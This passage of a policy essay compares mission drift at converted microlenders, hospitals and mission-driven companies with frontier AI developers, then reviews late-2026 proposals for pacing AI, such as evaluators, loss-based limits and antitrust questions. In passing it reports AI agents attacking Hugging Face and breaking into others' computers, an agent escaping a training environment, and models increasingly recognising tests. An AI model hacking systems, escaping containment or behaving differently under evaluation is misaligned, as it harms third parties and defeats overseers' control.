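Customers paid less, and many more of them gained a safe place to save. But loans grew most sharply in the year of conversion and the year after, which is hard to explain by borrowers gradually becoming richer. D'Espallier and colleagues say they cannot rule out mission drift. The conversions were most likely a partial success, giving more people a better service but serving fewer of the poorest. New charities can take over the customers left behind because a small lender is cheap to start, but replacing a frontier AI developer that drifts from its mission would take billions of dollars.

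### Hospitals that changed owners

Cutler and Jill Horwitz counted 330 American nonprofit hospitals, out of about 5,000, that became for-profit between 1970 and 1995. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on care, raise prices and turn away patients who could not pay.

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, followed older patients admitted to 133 hospitals that changed from public or nonprofit to for-profit ownership between 1984 and 1995. After adjustment for health and other differences, patients admitted one or two years after the change were 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients admitted at least five years before it. Profit margins rose and staffing fell. From the third year, death rates returned to their old level in the main analysis, but were still 5 points higher in an alternative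 analysis. Picone and colleagues suggest that the new managers cut skilled staff to raise profits, then relented when they saw the results. They found no such rise in deaths at 81 hospitals that changed in the opposite direction.

These results are alarming but uncertain. The 9-point estimate is based on only about 200 admissions, so it amounts to roughly 18 extra deaths, and its margin of error runs from about 2 to 17 points.

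A larger study in 2014 found no such harm. Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar ones. Converting improved hospitals' finances but did not change quality of care or death rates, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). Ashish Jha, the study's senior author, called ownership status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care, according to Harvard's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

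Both studies may be right. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, published hospitals' death rates for a few years from 1986, then stopped until the 2000s, when it began posting them on a public website. Later owners may therefore have had less opportunity to cut quality unnoticed. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) found that deaths inside hospitals, which are easy to count, did not rise after conversion, but complications from pneumonia did, which fits this explanation. If profit-seeking owners cut quality first where others are least likely to notice, AI companies should find it easier to keep promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety policy, than to maintain the quality of their internal tests.

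Evidence on prices and charity care is thinner. Picone and colleagues found no rise in what Medicare paid, but Medicare sets a fixed price for each diagnosis, so this is weak evidence about what private insurers paid. Joynt's team found no change in the proportion of poor or minority patients, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, but that proportion is only a rough guide to how much free treatment a hospital gives. A hospital that turns poor patients away also leaves neighbouring hospitals to treat them, a concern behind the Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (2001). A study of the converted hospital alone would miss that effect.

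### Companies that foundations control

Nonprofit foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the company's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes, because it holds special shares with extra voting rights. Novo Nordisk can therefore take investors' money without giving them control, much as OpenAI and Anthropic try to do.

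*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. Foundations seldom sold their companies, which borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Earlier Danish studies found that such companies were about as profitable as their competitors. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefits of foundation ownership, because founders usually hand over companies that are already successful. Still, they are good evidence that a company can stay competitive without profit-seeking owners.

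Foundation-owned companies are weaker evidence that a foundation will defend a mission that costs money. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's formal purposes is to provide a stable basis for the company's business, and the company helps sick people and earns money at the same time by selling insulin. When Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in 2025 and its share price collapsed, the foundation demanded faster changes to the board than the directors wanted. Seven of them left, and the foundation's chair took over. The foundation overruled the board to make the company more competitive.

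### Listed companies with a stated benefit

Few public benefit corporations are publicly traded, and all of them were much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI when ABC News looked at them in November 2026. Most have missions that fit easily with their business. The eyewear company Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for each pair it sells, which also attracts customers. After paying claims, the insurer Lemonade donates some of the leftover premiums to charities its customers choose.

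Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became a public benefit corporation in 2021, eight years after it went public. Its shareholders approved the change almost unanimously. Its stated benefits include making its customers' industries more productive and creating good jobs. A well-run software company would probably do both without that legal status, so shareholders had little to fear. None of these three companies has had a prominent dispute in which its public benefit cost investors a lot of money, so their survival is little evidence of what would happen in one.

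Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, faced pressure from investors. When it listed in 2015 it was a certified B Corp, meaning a nonprofit called B Lab had approved its social and environmental record. Its share price soon fell far below its first-day peak. In 2017 an investment firm that owned about 2% of the shares criticized the company's spending, and other investors bought shares. The board replaced the chief executive, and Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff. B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification. The new management declined, and Etsy lost its certification.

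Etsy's sales and share price then rose strongly, so the investors were probably right that it had been wasting money. Etsy also kept some of its environmental goals. Whether the change looks like mission drift or better management therefore depends on whether one valued the certificate.

The French food company Danone kept its legal status as a mission-driven company after its board removed the chief executive who had defended the mission. In June 2020 shareholders voted by more than 99% to make Danone an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal form for companies with stated social and environmental aims. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told them that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that companies should serve their shareholders. Nine months later the board removed Faber from both posts, after two investment firms with only a few percent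 of the shares campaigned for change.

Danone's shares had done worse than those of its main rivals, the pandemic had hurt its bottled water sales, and some critics thought Faber held too much power, so the dispute was not purely about the mission. But the near-unanimous vote for the mission did not protect him once investors were unhappy with their returns. Voting for it had cost shareholders nothing, so the vote was a poor guide to whether they would accept lower returns.

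### When the missions lasted

Control of votes made the clearest difference. Shares in Etsy and Danone were spread among many shareholders, so small investment firms could win over enough other shareholders to alarm the board. Neither company urgently needed new capital at the time, so a mission can be in danger long after the company has spent the money it raised. The voting arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic protect them better against such campaigns.

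Compartamos is a warning against relying on shareholders' votes alone to protect a mission. Shareholders who are meant to protect it may sincerely come to see growth as the mission if they profit when the company does. Organisations with a public purpose held two-thirds of Compartamos's shares and could have insisted on lower interest rates. But they also received two-thirds of the proceeds when the bank sold at a high price, and they could use the money for other good causes. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position with its 26% stake.

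Missions also lasted longer when they added to profit or cost little. AI safety partly fits this pattern, since business customers want models that don't delete their files or leak their data. But a long pause before releasing a profitable model is closer to what Etsy's and Danone's investors objected to, because it reduces revenue and mostly benefits people who aren't customers.

Measuring a mission helps only if the measure captures what matters. Compartamos could count its borrowers, whose number grew tenfold. It was harder to measure whether loans at such rates made them better off, and Compartamos had not studied this rigorously. AI companies are similarly tempted to concentrate on scores for policies and tests, because nobody can measure how much a precaution has lowered the chance of a catastrophe.

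The need for capital mattered most when lenders converted, and conversion was hard to undo once donors had moved on. In the study by D'Espallier and colleagues, at least half of the lenders received no donations or subsidised loans after converting.

### Where the comparison fails

These missions could partly succeed. A lender that gives half its loans to better-off customers still helps the poor with the other half. Some AI safety work can partly succeed too, such as filters that stop most attempts to get help with a biological weapon. But preventing a catastrophe may require a minimum level of care, so partial success in microfinance is no evidence that a partly careful developer can control a very powerful model.

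The other organisations could also learn from their mistakes. Compartamos lowered its rates after the outcry, and the hospitals that Picone and colleagues studied seem to have restored some of their staffing when too many patients died. An AI developer can also correct many failures after they happen, but perhaps not the one its mission is to prevent.

None of the firms needed capital on the scale of frontier AI. D'Espallier and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate that reaching the world's poor through microfinance would take $30 billion a year, a sum they consider almost impossible to raise from donors alone. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic alone spends almost $40 billion a year on computing power and infrastructure.

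A hospital or microlender can also refuse investors, stay small and still fulfil its mission, because it can keep treating patients or lending to borrowers whatever its competitors do. A small AI company that builds only safe models does not protect anyone from a larger rival's dangerous one, so its founders have a much stronger reason to accept investors' money.

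## Proposals to make caution less costly for every company

A company that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs loses sales, and its investors, employees and lenders can see the loss. Holding back may not make AI much safer either, since in Gan's race model rivals slow down only partly when one laboratory slows down alone. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits for the whole industry, so that a company would no longer fall behind for being careful.

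### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development made little sense. Models were then so weak that studying them to prevent later dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) explains why he changed his mind. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He now thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

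Amodei does not want to halt training. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
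3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators could help a cautious company prove to customers and officials that it was being careful, but they would not by themselves protect it from faster rivals. Limits across the democracies would protect it from its main American competitors. An agreement with China would weaken Amodei's argument that stopping would let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first.

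On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. It has also delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

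Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would otherwise put a new model to work on its successor every 60 days, or about six times a year. If all progress stopped during the wait, Anthropic's 14-day rule would cut this to about five times a year, and the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it to two or three. The real effect would be smaller, because older models and human researchers would keep working. The difference between the two waits is a rough guide to how much extra caution Anthropic thinks it can't take on unless its rivals do too.

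The delay in pretraining still goes a little beyond what Mowshowitz expected from the share filing, which he read as a refusal to pace development unless the industry did. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, but on the morning of the announcement they were up about 8%, at $98.85, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will accept such delays. Shareholders may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or hoped that a law would hold back Anthropic's rivals.

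### What an evaluator can tell outsiders

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They will monitor figures such as how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect these figures to change if companies coordinated on pacing, which amounts to admitting that competition affects how it runs its laboratory.

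In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms are more tempted to pull ahead when they can hide their progress. Evaluators inside every company could reduce that temptation by confirming that each company was keeping to a shared limit, without revealing to rivals how its models work. A director who wanted to wait could then assure investors that competitors were waiting too.

METR tried a version of this arrangement at Anthropic in October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable safety reason, but the same information would also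 be valuable to competitors, so readers cannot tell how much commercial secrecy influenced the cuts.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on the removed material. So readers know what kind of evidence is missing, which is more than they learn from most company reports. But they have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that METR says was often open to several interpretations.

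### OpenAI's limit on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's outline. It argues for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

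If every major developer stopped at the same point, investors could not easily move their money to a less scrupulous one. OpenAI similarly argues that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from being left behind. It says that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI is the only source for that cost. Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company with impatient funders would need answers to all three before it could rely on its rivals' promises.

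OpenAI's suggested yardstick comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had described it eight days earlier. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

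OpenAI measures this on its internal code, which it keeps out of training. The first two losses in the table appear in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The last comes from a passage by Pachocki quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). The middle column gives the constant probability that would produce each loss.

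| Loss | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so the score should remain useful even if AI takes over most of the research. He does not know what the next abilities will be, and he expects models to recognise tests more often and today's auditing methods to work less well. He therefore wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

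### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks: it would miss much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers.

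OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 illustrate the problem. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. According to The Rupture Brief, the whole difference arose after pretraining. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its products without crossing it, and investors would expect it to. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". If he is right, a badly chosen limit could increase the danger while making every company look careful.

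The two companies' scores are also not comparable, because each tests its models on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each give the next word a 25% chance. If one company treats the word as a single token, its model's loss is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens and its model gives each a 50% chance, the average loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to object, although its objection is correct.

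An outside evaluator could solve the comparison problem by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring the results per character. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan may not disagree by much, but nobody has yet agreed on what the other measurements should be.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They exclude some safety research and narrow product development, but they prefer to count too much as capability work so that companies cannot escape the limit by renaming projects. This might suit a company with investors better than a limit on what its models can do, because the company could keep serving customers and paying its leases.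 But the company would also have a strong incentive to label capability research as product development, and somebody would have to inspect its computers to detect this.

### The antitrust obstacle

Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It covers agreements on output as well as on price, so if the largest developers promised one another to release models later, or to make them less capable, a court could treat the promise as a conspiracy to give customers less. A good motive is a weak defence, as a society of engineers found in 1978 when the Supreme Court ruled against its ban on competitive bidding among members and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Businesses that lose antitrust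 cases can owe their victims three times the damage, which gives directors another reason to avoid such a promise.

A company can still limit itself and ask Congress to limit everyone. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories would adopt individually, which is legally safer than a contract. A court might still infer a secret agreement if rivals discussed their limits and then chose identical ones. Legislation avoids this problem because developers would be obeying the government rather than one another. That may be partly why Amodei moved from coordination in September to draft principles for a law in November.

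Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on release dates might be tempted to fix prices or divide up customers too. But without government permission or a law, an agreement to slow down would be legally risky even if the companies were sincere. An exemption for one published limit, with officials present at the talks, would be much harder to abuse than a general one.

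### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

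The accord asks no one to slow down, so it hardly affects the penalty companies face for being cautious. Investors had little to fear from it, which probably helped all six companies to sign. Amodei called it "a start". Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu relates that on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from inside the company months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

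Talks between the United States and China have done even less to bind developers. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded.

A hotline does not limit how fast either country builds AI. Amodei also wants to keep American controls on chip exports. A longer lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful, but China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back.

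### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and he thinks Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says more bluntly that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned.

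Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the closest precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

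METR takes no money from AI companies, so it does not have Arthur Andersen's conflict of interest, but it competes with those companies for staff, as Karpf's argument would predict. The redactions in its November assessment support his main point, because METR could disclose that evidence was missing but could not make Anthropic publish it. Amodei's November outline partly answers him by proposing that the law require embedded evaluators. Anthropic would then need the government's permission to send them away. Until Congress passes such a law, Karpf is right that the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill.

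*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a commercial explanation, which is that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic spends more than half its revenue on compute, so its shareholders might well welcome a rule that let every developer spend less. The rise in its share price on 30 November fits this explanation. But a policy can suit a company's finances and also make the world safer. These proposals are meant to make caution affordable, so investors' approval is not an objection by itself. It becomes one if investors like the proposals because they change very little or keep out competitors.

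Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspects the latter. He writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "functions like a moat" for the leading companies, and that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing. Some of Anthropic's staff do seem to believe in the danger. Trent himself reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. But people who sincerely believe in the danger can still propose rules that protect their own position.

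Whether leaders would gain depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is at 100 on a capability scale and another is at 94, and both gain a point a month, so the leader is six months ahead. A fixed ceiling at 103 stops the leader after three months and lets its rival catch up after nine. A speed limit that halves everyone's progress keeps the gap at six points but lengthens the lead from six months to twelve. OpenAI's fixed thresholds would therefore hurt the leader most, at least until it showed that it had the safeguards to pass the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to a speed limit and would do more to keep the leader ahead. Audits and evaluators would also burden small companies more, unless the law exempted those far from the frontier.

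OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should surpass people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes giving that decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments. Its members would have no shares to protect, but they would still need governments to enforce their decision and evaluators with access to the companies to check compliance.

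### Asking for limits after joining the race

Taking investors' money has given these companies a hearing that outsiders did not get. MIRI has campaigned for a halt to frontier development since 2024 without persuading any large developer. According to Trent, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. The White House accord followed less than three weeks later. The attack on Hugging Face had frightened many people by then, so Amodei does not deserve all the credit. Still, a request for limits is more convincing from a company that has something to lose, and the company's engineers know which limits are practical.

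Both companies have also shown that they can slow down a little. OpenAI paused its most capable models, and in September it said it would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", a clearer safety reason than it had given in June. The delay did not cut it off from capital, as Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

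The same companies helped create the speed they now want to limit, as Amodei partly concedes. One of his two reasons for slowing down is that AI is increasingly used to build AI, and Anthropic is among the companies doing this. If fewer safety-minded groups had entered the race, there might have been more time and fewer companies to bring into an agreement. But other developers might have reached the same point a few years later, with nobody at the frontier asking for limits.

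A binding limit would make even developers without a safety mission more careful. In the risk inequality, this would increase b, the risk that a safety-minded company removes by changing how others behave. A strict enough limit could remove more risk than safety-minded companies added by speeding up the race. No such limit exists yet. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, and so far Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.
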